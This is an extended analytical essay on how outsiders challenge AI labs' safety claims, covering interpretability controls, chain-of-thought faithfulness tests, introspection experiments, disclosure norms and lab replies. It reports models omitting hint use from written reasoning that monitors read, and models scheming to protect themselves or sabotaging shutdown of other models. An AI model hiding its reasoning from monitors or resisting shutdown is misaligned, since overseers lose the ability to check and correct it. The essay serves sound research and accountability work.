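Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores would reveal that a network had learned nothing. They took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They trained autoencoders on both the trained models and the random copies, usually with 64 times as many features as numbers in x and only 32 features active at once. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

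In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The researchers also ran the trained models on noise, giving each word a new random code every time it appeared, and scores fell to roughly chance. The scores could therefore be used to detect a complete lack of structure, but they were not a reliable way to tell whether structure came from learning.

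A random network still passes on information about which word it received. An autoencoder can pick this up and produce a feature that responds to one particular word, which is easy to describe and verify. The standard scores missed a difference between the random and trained networks. In the trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in the random networks they did not.

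The control serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial, because a high score means little until readers know what score a network with nothing to find would get. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well find meaningful features in trained models, but they object to treating average scores as proof. They originally called the paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the later title is closer to what they showed. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. None of the experiments used Claude, and the control doesn't address the separate evidence researchers get when turning up a feature changes a model's behaviour.

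### Google DeepMind's case against its own research

Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and released a large set of them for its open Gemma models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical safety task, detecting users who want help with something harmful.

The team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples. The team trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including jailbreaks new to both methods. It expected the autoencoders to do better on the new prompts, because a detector built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental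 patterns in the training data.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost relevant information.

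Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. They based this on their own failed applications and several by others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reported one of these in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), where they found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes. They admitted in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results had repeatedly fooled them until they looked for a stronger method to compare against. Their project and Smith's weren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

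The Google team also gave reasons to discount its result. The autoencoders had helped the team find misleading patterns in its training data, and removing those patterns made the task easier for the linear probes. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. But a method that is useful for suggesting what to investigate can still be bad at detecting a known danger, so a safety argument that relies on detection needs evidence that the method can do it.

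### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. This is useful only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later repeated the test on other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in the 2025 study, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 39% of the time.

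METR replied in August 2025 with a different task. Anthropic's kind of hint simply names an answer, so a model can follow it without working anything out. METR used questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue, and looked at clues that a model could use only by reasoning in writing. A clue might give the answer only as the result of a long calculation. METR also asked a different question, whether an automated monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model was using the clue. In these cases the monitor almost always could, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

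Both findings can be true. A model can leave out an influence it didn't need to write about, but it has much less room to leave out steps it can do only in writing. Anthropic's result is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete account of why a model gave an answer. METR's result supports monitoring for plans too complicated for the model to carry out without writing them down. A lab that relies on monitoring needs to show that the danger it has in mind would require such a plan, and to check again with each new model, because a more capable model may be able to do more without writing.

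Researchers also dispute what an omission means. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objected to the common practice of treating a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, as an explanation of its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short explanation must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. They then sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 answers would mention the hint, which was close to 90% for one model and the professor hint.

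That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because extra tries raise the score, as they do on a capability test. A model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent answers. Someone monitoring the model normally has only the one answer it gave. For two less conspicuous hints, extra samples made little difference, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that these look like real failures. Their causal evidence is stronger. They found that reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

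### A mistake in Anthropic's system cards

In 2026 the argument extended to Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic had written in them that hint tests no longer worked well because its newer models rarely used the hints. In one card, it said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, that this was a mistake. The Redwood researcher reran the tests and published *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*.

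All ten Claude models in the study followed hints, though the newer ones did so less than the older ones, especially when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a wrong hint on 24% of eligible questions when a black square marked the suggested answer in both the examples and the question. It almost never followed a user's wrong suggestion. These results make Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 partly defensible, since it said that the model ignored hints almost completely only "in some settings". The broader statement that no viable test remained is much harder to defend.

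The Redwood study also cast doubt on the original figures. It could not reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and acknowledged them far more often. Some of the difference probably came from the model used as a judge. The rate of acknowledgement was close to Anthropic's number when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts, and considerably higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same ones. There were no independent correct labels to show which judge was right. Young had found a similar problem when three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In Young's main results, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. Anthropic's 25% is better understood as a sign that omissions were common in one model than as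 a precise measurement.

The Redwood author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions and disclosed that an automated AI system ran the experiments. Tests like this one don't require access to model weights, but they now depend partly on what labs choose to release. For the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the study had to rely on summaries of the reasoning because the companies don't release the full text.

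### Can models detect changes to their own activations?

In October 2025 Anthropic reported that its models could sometimes notice and name a change to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the experiment. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during a new conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

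A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials. That result is consistent with an underlying false-report rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

The injection might have made Claude more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Claude might also have claimed to detect a thought because it was inclined to talk about bread. Lindsey changed the prompt so that Claude could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Lindsey also stressed that Claude usually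 failed, that the mechanism might be shallow, and that the results did not show human-like self-awareness.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on open models gave mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reported no effect in one of the largest open models. Its author concluded that introspection is not a general property of large models that have had post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The author still thought that Anthropic's post-training might produce it in Claude. *Introspection or confusion* easily reproduced the effect in small models but attributed it to noise from the injection. Lindsey's unrelated questions make this explanation less likely for Claude, but they don't rule out every form of it.

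*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a team that includes Anthropic staff and fellows, is the most detailed defence. The team studied 500 concepts in Google's open Gemma 3 27B and found one group of features that responds to injected patterns and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer no. When the team removed the model activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection, about as often as in trials with one, so it wasn't detecting anything.

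Other researchers accept that models can detect injections but question what this shows. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often noticed something unusual without being able to identify it. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to choose common, concrete words such as "apple", which was also one of the most common words in the false reports that Lindsey got from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Correctly naming the concept isn't strong evidence of introspection either, since adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread".

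*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) takes the objection further. It grants that detection is accurate but asks whether the model represents its own internal state or merely reacts to an irregularity and reports it. One test is whether the model can tell a disturbance in its activations from one in its prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which found signs of detection in open models that outwardly denied it, describes a study in which models could not reliably do this. In an earlier, related test, Lindsey injected a concept into Claude while it read an unrelated sentence. Claude could often report the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so it was not simply mistaking the injection for text. This doesn't show, however, that Claude could tell an injected thought from an equally strange prompt. The evidence for detection is now fairly good, but the case for calling it introspection is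 weaker.

### What a good challenge needs

A critic can design a control without access to the lab's model. For example, a critic could ask Anthropic to run Heap and colleagues' test on an untrained copy of Claude, and to give Claude matched disturbances to its prompt and its activations. A specific request is harder to dismiss than a general suspicion that the result is an illusion, and readers know in advance what would count against the lab's claim.

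Open code makes it easier to find out why two results differ. Anthropic released ready-made prompts for only three of its six hints and did not publish the exact instructions it gave its judge. The Redwood researcher had to rebuild the missing parts and could not fully explain why the results for DeepSeek-R1 differed. Critics have the same obligation as labs to release their code. The Redwood researcher and the team that examined Gemma both did so, which lets others check their work for mistakes.

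An open model also has to resemble the lab's model in the respects that matter to the claim. Results on Gemma suggest that post-training matters more than size for introspection, and a critic who tested only the model before post-training would have found no sign of it. Even when the models are well matched, a failure on Llama can refute a claim about large language models in general without refuting one about Claude, and a success on Gemma shows only that a mechanism is possible, not that Claude uses it. Criticism of a scoring method applies more readily to other models because the same score can mislead on any of them, although Heap and colleagues found that this also depended on the model's size.

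Labs can make such checks part of publication. When Anthropic published a report in 2026 on whether Claude has something like a "global workspace", a structure that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness, it also published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model. This is less demanding than a test designed jointly by people who disagree, but it gives readers something to compare with the lab's own account. The decisive experiment for a claim about Claude in particular still requires Claude's weights, so Anthropic has to either run it or give someone else access.

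## Whether to tell the lab before publishing

A critic who finds a problem with a lab's safety claim has to decide whether to tell the lab before publishing, which is called pre-notification. Pre-notification does not give the lab power to approve the criticism. But people often confuse four kinds of contact, and a critic who agrees to one can come under pressure to accept another.

A critic who gives a courtesy notice tells the lab what is coming and when, and asks for nothing. A critic who requests factual corrections asks the lab to point out mistakes before publication. Offering to publish a reply means giving the lab space beside the criticism, or a link from it. Requesting approval means letting the lab decide whether the criticism appears.

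Three behavioural scientists check other people's research on the blog Data Colada. Under their *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019), they send a draft to the researchers concerned seven days before publishing it and ask for corrections. They link to any written response, even a late one. If the response reveals a mistake that the researchers could have pointed out earlier, they may still correct the post, so researchers gain little by saving their best objection for the public reply.

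Letting the lab approve what is published is a much bigger concession. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Our Thinking on Only Publishing Approved Reviews* defends a policy of publishing nothing about a charity without its consent. The charities had shared budgets and internal documents, and the evaluator thought they would stop if they feared exposure. If they could not agree with the evaluator on something essential, it might drop the review, so readers could not tell whether a missing review meant bad news. An outside critic of an AI lab has received nothing in confidence, so they have no reason to give the lab this control in return.

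### Where the practice comes from

Security researchers have worked out the most detailed rules, which they call coordinated disclosure. For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when details would come out, but many fixes took more than six months and some never arrived. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, now gives vendors 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor fixes the flaw in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes them at the deadline. Vendors can get up to 14 extra days if they commit to releasing a fix within those days. They get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

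By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4.5%) without a fix available. We can't tell from these figures how fast the vendors would have moved without a deadline, but the team saw one vendor's response time improve by 40% over seven years. The vendor gets time to act but can't veto publication. If it says it won't fix a flaw, the team opens the report to public discussion and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer.

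Psychologists have argued over whether researchers should give earlier notice. In *A New Etiquette for Replication*, Daniel Kahneman (2014) complained that researchers were learning of failed attempts to replicate their work from finished manuscripts sent "as a courtesy". He wanted to prohibit this. Under his proposed rules, the replicator would send the original author a detailed plan after a pilot study but before collecting data. The author would have perhaps a month to suggest changes. The replicator could reject them but would have to explain why, and reviewers would have access to the whole correspondence. Kahneman reasoned that method sections leave out details that affect the result, and that the original author is more likely to know which ones matter.

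The obvious objection to telling the lab first is that a published method should be enough, and that a finding is weak if nobody can reproduce it without its author's help. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 published psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, gives some support to both sides. When the team asked for the materials of an old German study on television habits, two of the original authors, Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, warned that the answer scales no longer suited modern viewers. The team kept the old scales and got an effect of 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the original. The warning turned out not to matter, but nobody could dismiss it as an excuse because Schwarz and Strack had given it beforehand. In another case, the original authors found a statistical mistake after seeing the results. Klein and colleagues, who ran the project, corrected it, and the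 conclusion stayed the same.

Reporters usually ask the people they write about for comment without letting them approve the story. The Open Notebook's *What to Do When a Source Asks to See Your Unpublished Copy* (2020) explains why scientists often ask to see the draft. They are used to exchanging drafts for months during peer review, and reporters have misrepresented some of them before. A lab researcher who asks to see a critic's draft may have the same expectations and no wish to censor anything. The critic can still send questions instead, as reporters do.

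The debate closest to AI safety took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many critics of AI labs publish on its main site, the Effective Altruism Forum, or on the related site LessWrong. Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, argued that members of the movement should usually show a critical draft to the organisation concerned and allow about a week for a response. If the organisation gets no warning, he argued, its staff must either drop their other work to respond or reply late, when most readers of the criticism won't see the reply. The organisation may also know something important that the critic doesn't. Kaufman thought critics had no duty to change their drafts and could refuse to keep postponing publication. Critics who feared retaliation, or whose post was very time-sensitive, could skip the notice.

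By June 2023 the Forum also had a step-by-step guide with template emails. It advised critics to decide first whether they were willing to revise the draft, then to tell the organisation the publication date and how much back-and-forth they would accept. The Forum's moderators later encouraged critics to contact the organisation in almost all cases, and offered to do so on their behalf. But they said they would not ban anyone or remove a post for failing to give notice. When a reader asked whether this was a new rule, the moderators changed the word "norms" to "practices".

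### The case against giving notice

Even Kaufman conceded that the community would lose a few good posts to the practice, because some people write only if they can publish immediately. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight treats this as a central problem in *Arguing without warning*, reasoning that people already do too little careful checking of others' work because it brings little reward, and that every extra courtesy makes it rarer. Neither writer can say how large the loss is, since nobody can count the posts that people never wrote.

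Dynomight also argues that a critic is answering a text, not its author. If an author left out a better argument, readers still have only the weak one. And if the author settles the critic's doubts by email, other readers with the same doubts learn nothing. Authors may also not reply. Dynomight repeatedly asked a group of education researchers for numbers missing from their article and heard nothing. Two better-known writers then took up the matter and got no response either. This is a single anecdote, but critics can't know beforehand whether an author will reply.

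Notice also gives the other side time to change what it has published. Vetted Causes explained in *Request for Guidance* (2025) that it had reviewed two charities without contacting them because a charity could change the web pages the review cited. A charity could also correct a misleading claim and then say the review was about problems it had already solved. Commenters had a good answer to the first worry: save the pages with a public archive such as archive.org before making contact. This also helps with the second, since the critic can show readers what the charity said before the fix.

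The more serious danger is that if the critic waits for the organisation to be ready, the organisation can stop publication by never being ready. Vetted Causes faced a version of this problem two months later, when it first tried giving notice. It had promised the charity Sinergia at least 24 hours with its next article. Sinergia asked to see the draft before saying how long it needed. Vetted Causes did not answer that request, and sent the draft, without most of its citations, the day before it planned to publish. Sinergia objected, and Vetted Causes postponed the article and asked the Forum for advice in a second post, *Request for Guidance* (2025).

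One commenter, who had been promoting advance notice, thought 24 hours was far too short. The commenter also thought Vetted Causes could refuse Sinergia's open-ended terms as long as it said so, and suggested offering a new date five days later. A critic can avoid most of this trouble by putting a reasonable date in the first email, attaching the evidence, and saying whether corrections are welcome.

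### When the target is a billion-dollar company

Kaufman's case for notice depends partly on the size of the organisation. *Poll*, a Forum survey, asked readers how much notice was enough for an organisation with about seven full-time staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ people to deal with the press, and their replies can reach far more readers than most critics can, so they don't need a week's warning to be heard. The researchers who ran a disputed test may still be few and busy, and a considered answer from them is more useful than a quick one from the press office. Notifying a lab is therefore a way to get better information, and much less a matter of fairness.

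A large company can also use the notice period in ways that a small charity can't, such as briefing friendly reporters or publishing a favourable account of the same evidence first. This is a good reason to keep the notice short, and perhaps to send questions instead of the full draft. It is a weaker reason to give no notice, because a company with a large publicity staff can respond forcefully within hours anyway.

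Delay matters more when the subject is a frontier model, because the model may soon be replaced. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after 69 days. A week's notice would have used up a tenth of that time, and Kahneman's month would have used up over 40%. If a critic had written to Anthropic on the day of the release and allowed 90 days, the deadline would have passed three weeks after the next model came out.

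The best argument for giving notice is that the target knows things the critic doesn't. This argument is stronger for labs than for charities, because labs know how they ran their tests and outsiders often have to guess. Reed and colleagues showed the labs their audit before finishing it, so that the labs could correct wrong guesses. But dynomight's point about texts is also stronger for labs. If a lab has a convincing reason for a release but leaves it out of the system card, the card is still unconvincing.

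Careful wording resolves much of this conflict. In the discussion of Vetted Causes, a commenter distinguished between saying that a charity had not substantiated its claim to have served 10,000 meals and saying that it had not served them. A critic can establish the first from public documents, but the second may be wrong for reasons only the charity knows, so the commenter wanted the charity to have a chance to answer. Likewise, a critic doesn't need to ask OpenAI before saying that a card doesn't show that a model is safe. Saying that the model is dangerous, or that OpenAI knew it was, requires more evidence, so it is worth asking the company first.

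The *Poll* also raises the concern that organisations would publish less if critics could attack every detail without warning. This could happen with labs, since the law doesn't require anything like Anthropic's 212 pages, and the more a lab discloses, the more its critics have to work with. But a week's warning seems a small incentive to disclose by comparison. Critics can encourage disclosure more by giving a lab credit for it, as Righetti did with OpenAI.

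Supporters of notice meant it only for some organisations. Kaufman justified it by saying that people in the effective altruism community are "working towards the same goals". When a reader raised complaints about Amazon, Kaufman replied that the proposal covered only organisations within that community, and perhaps within similar communities with the same cooperative relationship. Safety researchers and frontier labs often disagree about whether they have such a relationship.

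The *Poll* left out most of the criticism that system cards attract. It excluded responses to an organisation's own fairly recent report or blog post, because its author saw them as continuing a conversation that someone else had started. The exclusion was meant to keep the question simple, so it doesn't show that voters thought such criticism needed no notice. In the comments, the author gave a similar reason for not expecting notice after an organisation takes a major public step, such as founding a company. The author said the organisation should be prepared for criticism, and the Forum needs to be able to discuss current events. The author also thought no notice was necessary for an argument about whether Anthropic employees had been honest about their ties to effective altruism, because they were speaking for a multi-billion-dollar corporation outside the movement and would never have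 come to the Forum to defend themselves.

Some critics of AI companies have given notice anyway. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023) examined Conjecture, a London start-up with about $10 million in funding and at least 22 employees. The critics sent Conjecture a draft and published the company's response with the post. They accused Conjecture's chief executive of misrepresenting the company, partly on the word of sources who had asked for confidentiality. Readers could not check those accusations and had little besides Conjecture's response to weigh against them. The critics also asked a small group of experienced alignment researchers for comments. A critic who doesn't want to warn a lab can still ask outside researchers to review a draft, which will catch many mistakes about published evidence.

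### Why an exploitable flaw is different

If a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a model give detailed help with a weapon and publishes the prompt at once, anyone can use it until the lab blocks it. Reporting it privately first gives the lab time to protect people outside the dispute. An argument that a system card overstates its evidence doesn't carry that risk, and delaying it leaves customers and officials relying on a claim that may be false. If the critic is wrong, publishing can unfairly hurt the lab's reputation, but the lab can answer in public.

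Delay can do harm with security flaws too, because someone else may find the same flaw. Google Project Zero gives this as a reason for having a deadline, and AI has made it more pressing. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, one participant questioned the value of secrecy when a researcher finds a flaw with an automated tool. An attacker can run the same tool, find the flaw and exploit it before the researcher publishes.

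Project Zero has been testing a way to release some of the information early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces who received the report, which product is affected and when the 90 days end, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports this way in November 2026, including several sent to Apple on October 30 with deadlines on January 28. The team thinks that knowing only that a flaw exists is of little use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws.

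AI researchers have tried to adapt these customs. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and a large group of colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. These would cover safety problems as well as conventional security holes. A shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one lab leaves the rest exposed. Warning a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and built FLARE-AI, which turns one submission into a report for many recipients. At its launch in July 2026 it was a demonstration that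 could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

Researchers often have trouble finding anyone to tell. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the vendors it studied had policies that did not mention AI. Another 39% dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. Many of these vendors build applications or sell data services, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier labs. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that frontier developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, yet researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Labs also report flaws to others, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports those it finds in other people's software.

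### Four cases

None of these writers set out rules for contesting a frontier lab's safety claims. The recommendations below come from applying their arguments to four kinds of dispute and are not established custom.

The simplest case is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence in the same report. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mostly criticizes conclusions of this kind, and anyone can check those criticisms against the labs' reports. Dynomight would publish without warning, and the exclusion in the Forum poll suggests the same. Kaufman's reasons for notice have little force here, because the lab chose what to print and can reply whenever it likes. The critic should read the footnotes and appendices first, as BITSS's *Guidance for a Constructive Exchange Between Reproducers and Original Authors* advises people who recheck social science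 research. A courtesy notice on the day of publication is enough. A short question to Anthropic could still have helped Stein-Perlman compare Anthropic's scores with METR's, since the two may have scored the tests differently.

A failed replication calls for much earlier contact. The Redwood researcher who reran Anthropic's hint tests, for example, had to rebuild unpublished prompts. Kahneman would have the replicator send Anthropic the plan before running the tests and publish the correspondence. Dynomight would require no contact at all. Kahneman has the better argument here, because a missing prompt can change the result, and public debate afterwards won't reveal what the prompt said. Labs replace their models so quickly that a month is too long to wait for a reply, but one or two weeks seems reasonable. If the lab doesn't answer, the replicator can run the tests anyway and tell readers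 which details were missing. After the tests, publishing the code improves accuracy more than sending the lab an early copy of the paper.

It is harder to decide whether to tell a lab first when the allegation is that it broke its own policy. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

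Supporters of notice would want it here, since an accusation of misconduct can do more damage than a complaint about weak evidence. Opponents would answer that the framework and the safety report were both public, and that a company shouldn't get to explain privately what its promises mean. A critic can dispute the meaning of a published promise without asking anyone, as long as the criticism quotes the company's clarification. But only the company knows whether it had put the safeguards in place, so before alleging that it hadn't, the critic should archive both documents, ask the company directly, and give it a few working days to answer. If it declines, the critic can report the question and the refusal.

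Both sides have reason to favour reporting an exploitable flaw privately. Even a critic who owes the lab nothing has a duty to the people whom the flaw could hurt. Dynomight's argument is about refuting what someone wrote, but a working jailbreak also gives people a way to misuse the model. The researcher should tell every developer whose model is likely to be affected and set a date for publishing the details. Ninety days is a familiar starting point, but a lab that can block a jailbreak by updating a classifier may need much less. If people are already using the jailbreak, Google Project Zero's seven days is a better guide. Some details may have to stay private after the deadline, such as a prompt that still extracts weapons instructions from models that can't be withdrawn.

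A researcher can contest the safety claim sooner than that. If a lab claims in a system card that its safeguards withstand determined attackers, the researcher can announce within days that the safeguards failed, name the model, and withhold the method until the lab has had time to fix the flaw. Readers would have to take the result partly on trust at first, but an independent tester who had seen the jailbreak work could confirm it without publishing the prompt.

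## How labs reply and how replies should be handled

A lab may want to reply to criticism whether or not the critic warned it beforehand. A right of reply gives the criticised party a fair chance to respond and to reach the same readers. The critic has to settle whom to ask, how long to give them, how much of the criticism to show them, where the reply will appear and who decides whether the criticism changes.

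If the dispute is about a test, the critic should ask the people who ran it for a reply. The critic should show them the exact claim and the evidence for it, because someone who sees only a summary may answer a claim the critic never made. The critic should publish the reply with the criticism or link to it near the top. The critic should keep control of the text but tell readers which objections they rejected and why.

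For most critics of AI labs, publishing a lab's reply is only a custom, but some media have a legal duty to publish replies. The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires member states to provide a right of reply, or something equivalent, to people and companies whose reputations a television programme has damaged with factual errors. France's press law of 1881 lets anyone named in a newspaper or periodical demand space for an answer. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law in 1974 that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked. An American who writes a newsletter about system cards therefore has no legal duty to publish a lab's answer. The EU rule would seldom help a lab either, since it covers factual errors on television, and a typical complaint about a system card is an opinion published online that the evidence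 is weak.

### Scores that companies can contest

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford, has published unusually full details of how it handles replies. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as whether they report tests of a model's risks. For the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023) sent ten companies their draft scores, with the source and reasoning behind each one. The companies had two working weeks to object and could cite only information that was public by September 15, 2023. All ten replied. Eight contested scores, an average of 8.75 each, and their total scores rose by an average of 1.25 points.

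Many objections came from misunderstandings of the questions, so the team clarified its definitions. It promised to keep the correspondence private and encouraged companies to publish their own responses. Privacy may have made the companies more candid, but it also kept readers from seeing the objections the team had rejected.

The team changed the procedure for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It asked 19 companies to report on themselves, and 14 did. During several weeks of emails and video calls after the first scoring, companies could disclose new information as well as contest their scores. Across the whole process, each company released new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Companies approved the release of their final reports, but the researchers decided the scores. The published reports show where a company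 had disclosed something useful that the researchers thought was not enough to earn a point, so readers could judge some of the disagreements for themselves.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index, and only seven submitted reports. The team compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, and sent all 13 companies their draft scores. Companies had a week to give a first response, which often led to long exchanges. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

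After 2023 companies could also gain points by disclosing more, so these bigger increases don't mean that the drafts had become less accurate. In 2023 a company could gain points only by showing that the researchers had missed or misjudged something public. The newer procedure is a good way to get information out of companies, but it favours those willing to put staff time into it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more scored considerably higher.

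The 2025 edition also suggests how much careful outsiders miss. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the team had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources that its members had searched. On an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found relevant information that they had overlooked. It also missed information on about eight questions per company, and experts had to remove irrelevant results. A company's own staff would presumably have known where to find the information.

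All this took a year. The index assessed the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025 and came out in December. That is fast enough for comparing companies' habits, but much too slow for resolving a dispute about whether one model's tests support its release.

The Future of Life Institute asks companies for information before it grades them. For its 2026 AI Safety Index, it emailed nine companies a 35-question survey on April 20. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey. The Institute passed the evidence to its reviewers on June 3 and later published the answers in full. Its methodology has no stage for companies to contest draft grades, so they can supply missing facts but can't point out a reviewer's mistake before publication. Answering the survey is also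 one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which gives companies a reason to reply but means the grade partly measures their cooperation with the Institute.

### What labs dispute

A lab can dispute the facts, the test method, the interpretation of the result, or the critic's standing to complain. Many replies mix these objections, and it helps to separate them because each calls for a different response.

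Factual objections are the easiest to settle. Companies that contested their 2023 transparency scores had to cite a public document, which the researchers could read. If a lab says a critic is wrong about something unpublished, the critic can ask for evidence. If the lab refuses, the critic can still publish the lab's objection and note that nobody outside the lab has checked it.

If a dispute is about how a test was set up, rerunning the test may be more useful than exchanging more statements. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models sabotaged attempts to shut down other models. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of a goal, and that businesses rarely write such prompts. Dawn Song,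 one of the experimenters, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. Fortune printed her answer beside the objection, so readers learned at once that the usual explanation might not apply. Anyone with the prompts could check whether she was right.

More testing doesn't help when the two sides disagree about what the same words mean. For example, OpenAI told the Midas Project that it had misread the company's safety framework. In such cases, the critic should quote the disputed passage and the lab's reading of it so readers can compare them.

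Replies about the critic's standing need the most care. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported the company's response to three former safety researchers who said they had lost their jobs for warning about the dangers of AI. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, an accusation they disputed. Their conduct is relevant to why OpenAI fired them but has little bearing on whether their warnings were correct. A critic's motives and record generally matter when readers have to take the critic's word for something, as with confidential sources, and much less when anyone can repeat the analysis.

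Critics can deal with some of these objections in advance. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google, one of the companies it scored. The team disclosed this, said that the scores were final before Klyman started, and had a colleague review Klyman's contributions.

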